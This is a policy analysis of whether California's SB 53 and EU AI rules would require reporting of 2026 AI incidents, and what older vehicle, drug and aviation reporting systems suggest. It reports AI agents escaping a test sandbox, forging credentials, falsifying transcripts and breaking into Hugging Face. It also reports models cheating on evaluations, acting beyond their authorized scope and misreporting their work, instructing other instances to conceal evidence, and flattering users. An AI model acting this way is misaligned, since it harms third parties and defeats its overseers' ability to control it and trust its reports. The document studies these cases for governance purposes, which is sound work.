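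That last finding helps OpenAI less than it might appear to, because SB 53 refers to deception of the developer and doesn't require that an employee be deceived. The scorer is OpenAI's software, and OpenAI relies on its results. A simpler example is that agents forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services on July 13, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forging a credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word, so this element is probably met, although one could object that hackers use false credentials all the time and that almost any break-in would then count as deception.

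The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The forged credentials clearly did, since they defeated a limit on what the agents could reach. The false transcripts are a weaker example because they were mainly meant to protect a test score. However, developers also read transcripts to find out what their models have been doing, and the same method would deceive a safety reviewer just as well.

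The exclusion for evaluations doesn't seem to help OpenAI either, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, not deception. OpenAI's August technical report also records that related behavior began outside evaluations. In May, agents in training runs were leaving each other messages and trying to get around their internet restrictions, in one case to complete a spreadsheet. By May 26, some had gotten online.

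The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, and there is now a better argument for it. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are on SB 53's list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and only the scale was missing. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". After publishing that, it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the incident demonstrated no added risk.

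OpenAI could still argue that the event falls short on this element. It found that its production safeguards can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100, and it has restricted access to the research model's weights. A loss of control does not necessarily threaten 50 lives, and the agents were trying to get test answers. The statute sets no baseline, so a developer could decide either way in good faith. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the event probably falls short, which is still the safer prediction, but the case is much closer than it looked in July.

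Cal OES ruled the breach out at a hearing on August 10, 16 days before the two reports with this evidence came out. Mission Local quotes only the agency's conclusion. OpenAI's witness at the same hearing, John Lindsay, was more cautious. He said he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation was unfinished, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

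The Anthropic cases are easier to classify. Claude broke into other organizations' systems, and its malicious package misled the people and programs that installed it, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe Claude deceiving Anthropic. The cases therefore don't meet the first element of the deception category. Meta's case probably doesn't meet it either, if a configuration error explains what happened.

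### Who could have filed a report, and when

Several people had useful information before July 21, but none of them had all of it.

| Possible reporter | What they knew | What they could file in California |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late May: agents exchanging messages and getting online. June 27 and July 5: security alerts. July 20: the link to Hugging Face | A report to Cal OES, mandatory if the event met the definition |
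| An OpenAI employee | Whatever her own team had seen | A report through the public portal, or a protected one to the Attorney General if she met SB 53's conditions |
| Hugging Face | By July 16: an AI agent had attacked it. From July 20: the agent was probably OpenAI's | A voluntary report through the public portal |
| A member of the public | What the companies published on July 16 and 21, and the reports of August 26 | The same |

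OpenAI had the most to report, and it had the information early. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

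The 15-day deadline depends on which of these dates counts as discovery. If it was July 20, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack, a report would have been due on August 4. If it was July 5, the report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If it was the May sighting, the report would have been due by about June 10, the only one of the three deadlines early enough for a report to serve as a warning. But the agents had no known victim then, so the catastrophic-risk element would have been even harder to meet.

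Cal OES would have learned little from a report with SB 53's four items in any of these cases. OpenAI could have given the dates, written two sentences about the escape and the break-in and one on deception, and answered yes to the question about internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would want to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how hard the test environment was to escape, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how the company planned to restart testing. None of the four items covers these questions. The earlier incidents turned out to be the most damaging part of the story, because they showed that OpenAI had seen warnings and carried on. OpenAI didn't mention the May sighting or the alerts of June 27 and July 5 in its July announcement, which is far longer than anything the form requires.

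Cal OES could have learned of the research model from OpenAI's regular risk summaries only if OpenAI had assessed the model's risk. The duty, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, is to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI may not have assessed the risk from a prototype that only a few of its staff used.

An employee on the team that noticed the agents in May could have used the public portal, but SB 53 would have protected her only if she went to the Attorney General or another listed recipient with evidence of a mass danger or a violation of the act. A few agents sharing notes about a missing file would hardly have been evidence of a mass danger. A violation was a more promising ground for a report. OpenAI has said that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on the July tests. An employee who knew that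 could have checked whether the company's published safety framework promised such monitoring.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had confirmed the attack but didn't know who was behind it. It thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one, so it couldn't have named a developer, shown that a frontier model was involved, or argued that the model had deceived anyone at the company that made it. Hugging Face went to law enforcement instead, and The Decoder reports that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. That was sensible, since the FBI could investigate an unknown attacker and the SB 53 form is of little use without a known model.

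Each company also had information the other needed. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The two companies made the connection on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. A state office with reports from both might have matched them a little sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported the July 5 compromise, which SB 53 probably didn't require.

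In late July, a portal report from a member of the public could only have repeated what the companies had announced. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, Fortune (2026) reported. From late August, an outsider could have filed a much stronger report citing the forged credentials, the false transcripts and OpenAI's own statements about loss of control, but Cal OES would not have been required to read it.

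Anthropic's cases also show that outside organizations can't report intrusions they haven't noticed. When Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27, the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light only because Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer does not miss the deadline if it fails to discover an incident because it didn't look through its test records.

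According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This case is also awkward for SB 53, which places the duty to report on the developer, because the developer in such a case may know only what the tester tells it.

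### The same events under EU law

The Hugging Face breach probably doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It caused no death or serious harm to anyone's health. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so even if a website for sharing models could count as critical infrastructure, the disruption wasn't irreversible. The cleanup cost the company money, but that doesn't seem to amount to "serious harm to property".

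A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights is the most plausible of the four outcomes, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the agents had copied Europeans' personal data, the incident might have been reportable on that ground. Lindsay told the California hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. The private files that the technical report describes most fully were test material, though agents also copied source code and credentials.

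The Code of Practice fits better. OpenAI has signed it, so the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would apply. Agents that nobody controlled spent days inside another company's production systems and obtained administrator-level access, which should count as serious. Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on July 25. OpenAI would not have had to show that the models deceived it or that the event increased the risk of a catastrophe.

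The AI Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack. The clearest link to EU law is the small part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the Act's reporting duty did not apply, even though the behavior would have been almost the same.

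Anthropic is also a signatory, and it had released two of the three models in its July disclosure. It identified all three incidents on July 24, so any report would have been due on July 29. It is debatable whether several hundred rows of data and some stolen credentials amount to a serious breach.

The AI Office had no power to fine anyone in July. Hugging Face could have filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's reporting only through the downstream channel, and only if it had built a product on an OpenAI model.

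The EU rules seem to cover more incidents in practice. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission.

### What OpenAI told the authorities anyway

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, much sooner than SB 53 would have required it to tell the state. It followed up with updates in July, a presentation at a security conference in August, and the technical report. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Lindsay told the California hearing that OpenAI had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its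 own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also asked for SB 53 to go further.

OpenAI was more open than any of the reporting laws would have required, and it deserves some credit for that. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and called in the FBI, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. It had more choice about disclosing the earlier warnings, which did not become public until August. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation, which did not examine the company's safeguards or how well it had responded.

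Hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company unrelated to their test, but in the state's view OpenAI had nothing to report. If the agents had also disrupted a data center's cooling system and burned a technician's hand, OpenAI would have had to report the burn to Cal OES within 15 days, assuming their escape counts as a loss of control. That duty would not have depended on showing deception or catastrophic risk.

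## Testing the rules on deception, flattery and cheating that injure no one

Most misbehavior by AI models is less dramatic than the July 2026 break-ins. A model flatters its users, cheats on a test or omits something when describing its own work, and usually nobody gets hurt. The table applies the California and EU triggers to four such cases and, for comparison, to a death. The last column shows whether someone outside the company would have both the evidence and a channel that covers the case.

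| Case | California category | EU serious incident? | Open to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes ChatGPT flatter users (April 2025) | None | No, unless a user's health suffered serious harm | Barely: users have the evidence, but only the EU complaint tool might accept it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on METR's tasks (2026) | None | No | No: the findings are public, but no channel covers them |
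| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in alignment tests (2026) | Probably none | No | No |
| A model hides its actions from its developer during internal work | Deception, if it demonstrates enough catastrophic risk | No, unless it involves a serious cybersecurity breach | No, though an employee could report it |
| A user dies after long chatbot conversations | Unclear; possibly loss of control | Probably | Yes, though California may reject the report |

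### A chatbot that flatters its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback. SB 53 was not yet law, but the same update today would fit none of its categories, and this result is the clearest of the five. Flattery alone doesn't injure anyone, and the model was not hiding anything from OpenAI, whose own training had produced the behavior.

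In the EU, whether the chatbot's flattery counts as a serious incident depends on what happened to individual users. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health. If the chatbot had applauded a user's decision to stop taking her medication and she had ended up in the hospital, that could be a serious incident, but months of flattery without such harm would not be.

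A user could also try the AI Office's complaint tool, which covers ChatGPT. The closest rule she could cite is the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. But the ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend ChatGPT to flatter users.

### Cheating on evaluation tasks

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

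METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. The cheating injured nobody, but it left the evaluators unable to say how capable the model was.

California's law does not cover this. The model cheated an outside tester, and the rules of a test task are not OpenAI's controls. Whether the model also deceived OpenAI is less clear, because OpenAI relies on METR's results. But METR concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes it hard to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations does not apply, because METR wasn't trying to elicit cheating.

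The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more alarming case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI had accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Because this was a near miss, it is not a serious incident in the EU. In California it would count only if it met the deception category, which requires deceiving the developer.

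### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done.

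These results are probably not reportable in California, because SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion most likely applies even when a test gives the model an ordinary coding job and compares the model's account of its work with the logs, since the developer runs the test to bring out false reports if the model is prone to them. A critic could argue that such a test doesn't "elicit" deception because it only observes how the model normally behaves.

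Without the exclusion, Astra would come closer to the deception category than a model that only lies about finishing its work. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes a model that could act beyond its instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. A false report can keep the people who enforce a limit from learning that the model broke it. Catastrophic risk would still be hard to show. In the EU, the test results are not a serious incident because they didn't lead to any of the four harms in the definition.

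### A model that hides its actions during internal work

Something like this has happened at OpenAI. The company told METR about incidents, some of which it had found by monitoring its internal use of models. METR noted that the incidents included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also mentions a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions.

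If a model does this during ordinary work, the behavior probably meets every element of the deception category except catastrophic risk, and either side could cite METR's report on that element. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such overt misbehavior, because that suggests OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. A developer could cite this to argue that the incidents did not demonstrate increased risk. But METR also warned that future models may learn to evade the monitoring, and that the attempts at concealment make this especially plausible. A company that wants to avoid reporting has a respectable argument, and SB 53 sets no threshold for how much concealment is enough.

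The EU's Code defines deception much more broadly, to cover behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. But deception alone doesn't start any of the Code's reporting deadlines.

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's incidents only because the company shared them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. An evaluator in that position might also breach its contract by sending the details to Cal OES. SB 53 bans contract terms that prevent such reports, but the ban protects only covered employees.

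### A death after long conversations

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for hours every day over four months and writes that he wants to die. The developer trained the chatbot to direct people like him to help, but it increasingly agrees that his situation is hopeless. He then takes his own life. The case is realistic, as families have sued AI companies over deaths after long chatbot conversations. The harm is acute, with a specific date and victim.

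The only category in SB 53 that might fit is loss of control, which the act doesn't define. The developer could say that it was able to switch the chatbot off at any time. His family could cite the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It describes loss of control as including the inability to "reliably direct" a model, which arguably covers a chatbot that abandons its safety training over a long conversation. But the document mainly discusses models that act autonomously or evade control, and a broad reading would count almost any fatal malfunction as loss of control. The developer would probably win this argument, and it could also dispute that the chatbot caused the death.

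The EU's rules fit better because they cover deaths that an AI system "indirectly" leads to. A company that has signed the Code must report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that there is a causal link. The Code also directs companies to look for such cases in police reports, the media and social media posts.

It is still unclear how indirect the link can be. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) discusses what counts as a serious incident for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance does not address the separate duty of model providers under Article 55, which is the duty that matters for most general chatbots.

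The man's relatives may have the whole conversation on his phone, so this is a rare case in which outsiders hold the main evidence. They can file it with Cal OES and argue that the case counts as loss of control, but the agency may leave it unread. In Europe, under the Code, companies should tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting such information to the company or the AI Office.

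### Why tendencies miss the trigger

A tendency in a model's behavior usually has no specific date. METR's main finding about Sol was a rate of cheating across many tasks, and someone reporting it in California would have to choose one test run, which would look trivial by itself. The EU's Code, by contrast, accepts approximate start and end dates. The flattery update is unusual in having fairly clear dates for both, because the behavior began with a release and ended with a rollback.

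The wording of California's deception category leaves a little room for reporting a persistent habit rather than a single event. It describes "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", while the other three categories describe events. The rest of the act suggests that a habit would not count, since both the form and the 15-day deadline are designed for an event with a date.

Harm from a tendency is also spread in small amounts across many people. If 100 million people used a flattering chatbot and 1% of them each lost $1,500 on a business idea it praised, the total loss of $1.5 billion would exceed California's threshold. But as with the deaths from slightly wrong dosing advice, no single incident would have caused it.

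The EU concept of a "widespread infringement" suits this pattern better. It means a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals, even if nobody is seriously injured. But the conduct must be illegal, which flattery usually isn't, and the concept belongs to Article 73, which covers high-risk systems and not general chatbots.

Most evidence of deception is inside the company, and a user can't get it by questioning the model. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI found the cheating by reviewing full records of what the models did, using an automated monitor it had checked against known examples. A customer using a chat window has no such records or monitor. OpenAI's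 framework lists user feedback as one way of detecting incidents, but the company investigates and decides for itself whether the law requires a report.

The exclusion for evaluations removes many of the remaining cases, because developers are most likely to find deception in tests designed to reveal it. The exclusion makes sense because, if failed tests were reportable, the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most to report, and others might test less. But it assumes that behavior in tests can be separated from behavior in real use, which is becoming harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would show its worst behavior in ordinary work, where the law applies but the developer may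 be watching less closely.

### Whether an emergency office should receive such reports

One could argue that these gaps are sensible. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, so a rule that made cheating reportable would apply to all of them. Cal OES could do little with thousands of accounts of models exploiting bugs in tests. Researchers can run the same tasks on many models and compare the results, which is much more informative than separate complaints.

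Published research has also worked fairly well in these cases. METR and AISI described the cheating in detail. OpenAI acknowledged instances of GPT-5.6 "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own report on the model, as R&D World noted. OpenAI shelved Astra without a government order, and withdrew the flattery update after users complained publicly.

This argument is strong when applied to flattery and cheating on tests. A state emergency office has no particular expertise in either, and outsiders can study both once a model is available.

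It is much weaker for concealment inside a company, because publication there depends on the company's consent. METR cautioned that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when deploying a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI never released Astra, so the act didn't require it to publish anything about the model's deception. A company could keep using such a model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

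### Developers' confidential summaries

In California, the state is most likely to learn of such findings from the regular summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to Cal OES. These developers' frameworks must cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. An assessment of that risk could naturally include a model that asks another instance to hide evidence. It could also include Astra's failure to report its actions, if OpenAI kept using the model internally.

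The summary format also suits reports of tendencies, because it doesn't require an incident date. A developer could report that its agents tried to hide an action in 40 of every 100,000 tasks this quarter, up from 10 last quarter. Cal OES would then see a trend that no single incident report could show.

But the act requires a summary only of assessments the developer has made, and sets no minimum standards for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules give companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. OpenAI's framework says its risk process covers internal use only "in some cases". The framework's levels for loss of control, most of which the company calls exploratory, describe what a model can do, such as reliably evading detection, rather than how often it misbehaves. A model that constantly but clumsily hides its mistakes might therefore stay at the lowest level.

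Flattery is even less likely to appear. OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and doesn't clearly include a chatbot that tells millions of people their ideas are brilliant. The company also says its approach to assessing the risks in this category is still exploratory.

Findings that do reach Cal OES may also stay there. The act doesn't require the agency to review the summaries or include them in its annual report, and the provision for sharing reports with lawmakers and the federal government doesn't mention them. Arnold and Llerena argue that states should share information about deceptive behavior even when it doesn't lead to a reportable incident, because it is much less useful if only one agency has it.

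SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers the summaries. If a developer found in an assessment that a model had repeatedly disabled its monitoring, but told Cal OES in the summary that oversight was working well, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. He would first have to learn what was in the assessment, most likely from an employee who had read it.

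## What vehicle, drug and aviation reporting systems show about public reports

Public reports can reveal a defect that harms a few people at a time, but usually only if someone compares the reports. Governments have spent decades collecting reports of car problems, drug side effects and aviation mistakes. These systems handle many of the kinds of slow or scattered failure that SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out, with mixed results.

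### The General Motors ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars built from 2003 onward, a light knock to the key could turn the ignition out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

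Drivers had been reporting the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, for more than ten years. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's review, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), counts 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and the first recall notice, though not all of them concerned the switch. Only 72 mentioned an injury and three a death, so a rule accepting only reports of casualties would have excluded more than 99% of them. It would also have excluded some of the clearest evidence, such as a driver's September 2003 complaint that the engine had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour.

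NHTSA's contractors filed that complaint under headlight switches. GM was also inconsistent, labeling similar reports from its own staff "engine" in one case and "electrical" in another. One NHTSA employee was the first to read every complaint, about 330 a day by 2014. He spent half his time on other work, which left roughly 44 seconds for each complaint. He set aside about 90% of all complaints, and 97% of those about the recalled GM cars in roughly the year before the recall.

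The specialists who read the rest didn't fully understand when the air bags were supposed to deploy, so they never connected the air bag failures with the stalling engines. In 2007 a screener proposed an investigation, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel declined and did not record why. One investigator had argued that these cars drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar models, but his comparison covered only air bags, so it would not have shown that the cars were also stalling.

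Earlier that year, seven years before the recall, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off in the same model. The trooper concluded that the switch had probably kept the air bags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file containing the trooper's report but did not note the link between the switch and the air bags.

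The DOT Office of Inspector General made 17 recommendations, including clearer guidance for people filing complaints, better training for screeners, and written reasons for deciding not to investigate. NHTSA accepted all of them.

### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators rely partly on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) compares what reporting systems received with what researchers found through intensive monitoring. Across 37 studies in 12 countries, a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

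More recent figures are similar. Swiss health professionals have a legal duty to report serious reactions, yet according to *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, a 2023 study found reports for only 5% of hospital admissions caused by a drug reaction and 12% of the deaths that followed. But rates vary a lot. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national program. It also notes that one Australian center reported about 72% of its severe skin reactions.

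Some people don't report because they don't recognize what they are seeing. In the survey behind *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 78% of the professionals who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had noticed a suspected reaction. Others don't know that they are required to report. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew of this duty. Few chatbot users are likely to know that Cal OES takes reports about AI.

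Regulators can find dangerous drugs despite these gaps because they compare shares of reports instead of totals. The method is called disproportionality analysis, and a common version uses this ratio:

> (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about a new drug, and 40 of them, or 2%, mention liver failure. It also has 200,000 reports about other drugs, and 1,000 of those, or 0.5%, mention liver failure. (These numbers are invented.) The ratio of the two percentages is 4, which is a signal worth investigating. If doctors report only 6% of all reactions, but do so evenly across drugs and reactions, the ratio stays the same.

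Reporting rates are rarely steady. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes how reports rise after a drug's launch, and again when a newly identified side effect becomes well known. A signal also doesn't establish the cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

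### Near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976.

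The system accepts near misses because they can have the same causes as crashes, and the crew is still alive to explain them. The US nuclear regulator goes further and requires reports of many precursor events even if they never came close to causing harm, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes an incident system for AI.

Pilots who report a near miss are often reporting their own mistake, so they need protection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can punish them, but NASA receives the reports, removes the names and sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter as a receipt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) rules out using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will still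 waive the fine or suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident;
- wasn't involved in a crime or an accident and didn't show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation found against her in the previous five years;
- filed a report with NASA within 10 days.

A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and can phone the reporter with questions. NASA has issued about 8,150 safety alerts from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. A 2023 alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge and repaint them.

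Anyone can file an aviation safety report, but commercial pilots sent more than half of the reports in February 2026. Aviation reporting is therefore better evidence for a channel used by AI developers' own engineers and testers than for one used by the public.

*Beyond Training* (2026) applies the aviation lessons to AI, drawing on work by Chatzipanagiotis. It favors separating reporting from liability and keeping investigators independent of both companies and regulators. California has part of this arrangement, because incident reports go to Cal OES rather than the Attorney General, but SB 53 has no counterpart to the FAA's waiver. The aviation model suits honest mistakes by individuals but would be harder to justify for a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

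### How the AI portals compare

Six features mattered in the older systems, and the AI portals have few of them.

| Feature | Cal OES portal | EU AI Office tools |
|---|---|---|
| Low bar for filing | Anyone may file, but must argue that the event meets the definition | Fairly low for people with a professional tie to a provider; others must allege a breach |
| Structured fields | Date and internal use; the statute doesn't require the model's name or the type of failure | Country and alleged breach, in the complaint tool |
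| Enough volume to compare | No figures published | No figures published |
| Analysts | Number unknown; review of public reports is optional | Three people receive whistleblower reports |
| Feedback | None required | Normally within three months for whistleblowers; none promised to others |
| Published data | Yearly totals of reviewed incidents | Formal decisions, but no count of complaints |

The missing fields would be the easiest problem to fix. An analyst can't calculate a ratio like the one for liver failure unless each report names the model and the type of failure. But the options need to be in plain language. NHTSA's form asked drivers to choose from 18 categories of car parts, and the agency's screener estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong ones. Many AI users would have similar trouble choosing between "deception" and "error". A form could instead ask what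 the model reported doing and what the records show it did.

The case for a low bar is less clear. The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed considered these older systems before the legislature passed SB 53. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere had risked "drowning signal in noise". *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* offers some support for this, attributing the recent growth in drug reports there mainly to members of the public reporting non-serious reactions.

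But the group also wanted the agency to search the reports for unexpected risks and widen the criteria as it learned more. SB 53 adopted a narrow definition but didn't give Cal OES the power to widen it. Asking people to give legal reasons why an incident qualifies also discourages reports that might show what the definition misses.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. They argue that developers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding these incidents depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may have included staff as well as customers, but the figure suggests that automated monitoring misses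 many incidents.

Analysts are the most expensive part of a reporting system. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that one of the early choices California still has to make is how to triage incident information. One member of their writing group has since moved to Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who has studied the problem.

### From 1,000 misbehaviors to a reviewed report

A rough calculation, using only invented percentages, shows how quickly reports can disappear. Suppose people notice 1,000 cases in which a model deceives someone, cheats or evades a limit.

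| Step | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The person recognizes it as something to report | 20% | 200 |
| The person files a report | 10% | 20 |
| The event meets the legal definition | 5% | 1 |
| The agency reviews the report | 50% | 0.5 |

The agency would review one qualifying report for every 2,000 misbehaviors that people noticed. Of those misbehaviors, 2% would get through the first two steps, compared with the 6% that Hazell and Shakir's median implies for medicines. A lower figure seems reasonable for members of the public with no training and no duty to report.

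A publicity campaign that doubled the share of people who file would raise the number of usable reports from 0.5 to 1. If the agency instead accepted 80% of the reports it received, including those about near misses and tendencies, and reviewed every one, it would have 16 usable reports even if the public reported no more often.

The difference matters more at scale. If people noticed a million misbehaviors a year, the narrow system would produce 500 reviewed reports and the broad one 16,000. Spread evenly over 10 models and 10 types of failure, that is 5 reports per combination in the narrow system and 160 in the broad one. Five are too few for a reliable comparison, but 160 would probably be enough. Staff would have to read 20,000 filings in the broad system, which at 10 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two people working full time. Investigating the signals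 would take additional time.

The calculation treats all misbehaviors alike. Serious cases would probably pass each step more often, although the drug figures suggest seriousness helps less than one might expect. The calculation also starts with misbehaviors that someone noticed, so it leaves out every successful deception.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Drivers complained about the same switch for a decade, but a model may change within weeks, so reports about models need an exact date and, if possible, a version. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and a complaint that named only "ChatGPT" would soon have been hard to interpret. Some tendencies outlast a version, and cheating on tests seems to be one of them. Analysts could look for these across a developer's successive models.

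An AI model's failure can also be hard to reproduce. In 2005, a car dealer's service manager confirmed one driver's complaint by hitting her keychain with his knee. By contrast, if a model falsifies a log in one of every 500 runs, a reviewer who repeats the task 10 times has a 98% chance of never seeing it happen. She would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A saved record of the original episode is therefore much more valuable than a description of it.

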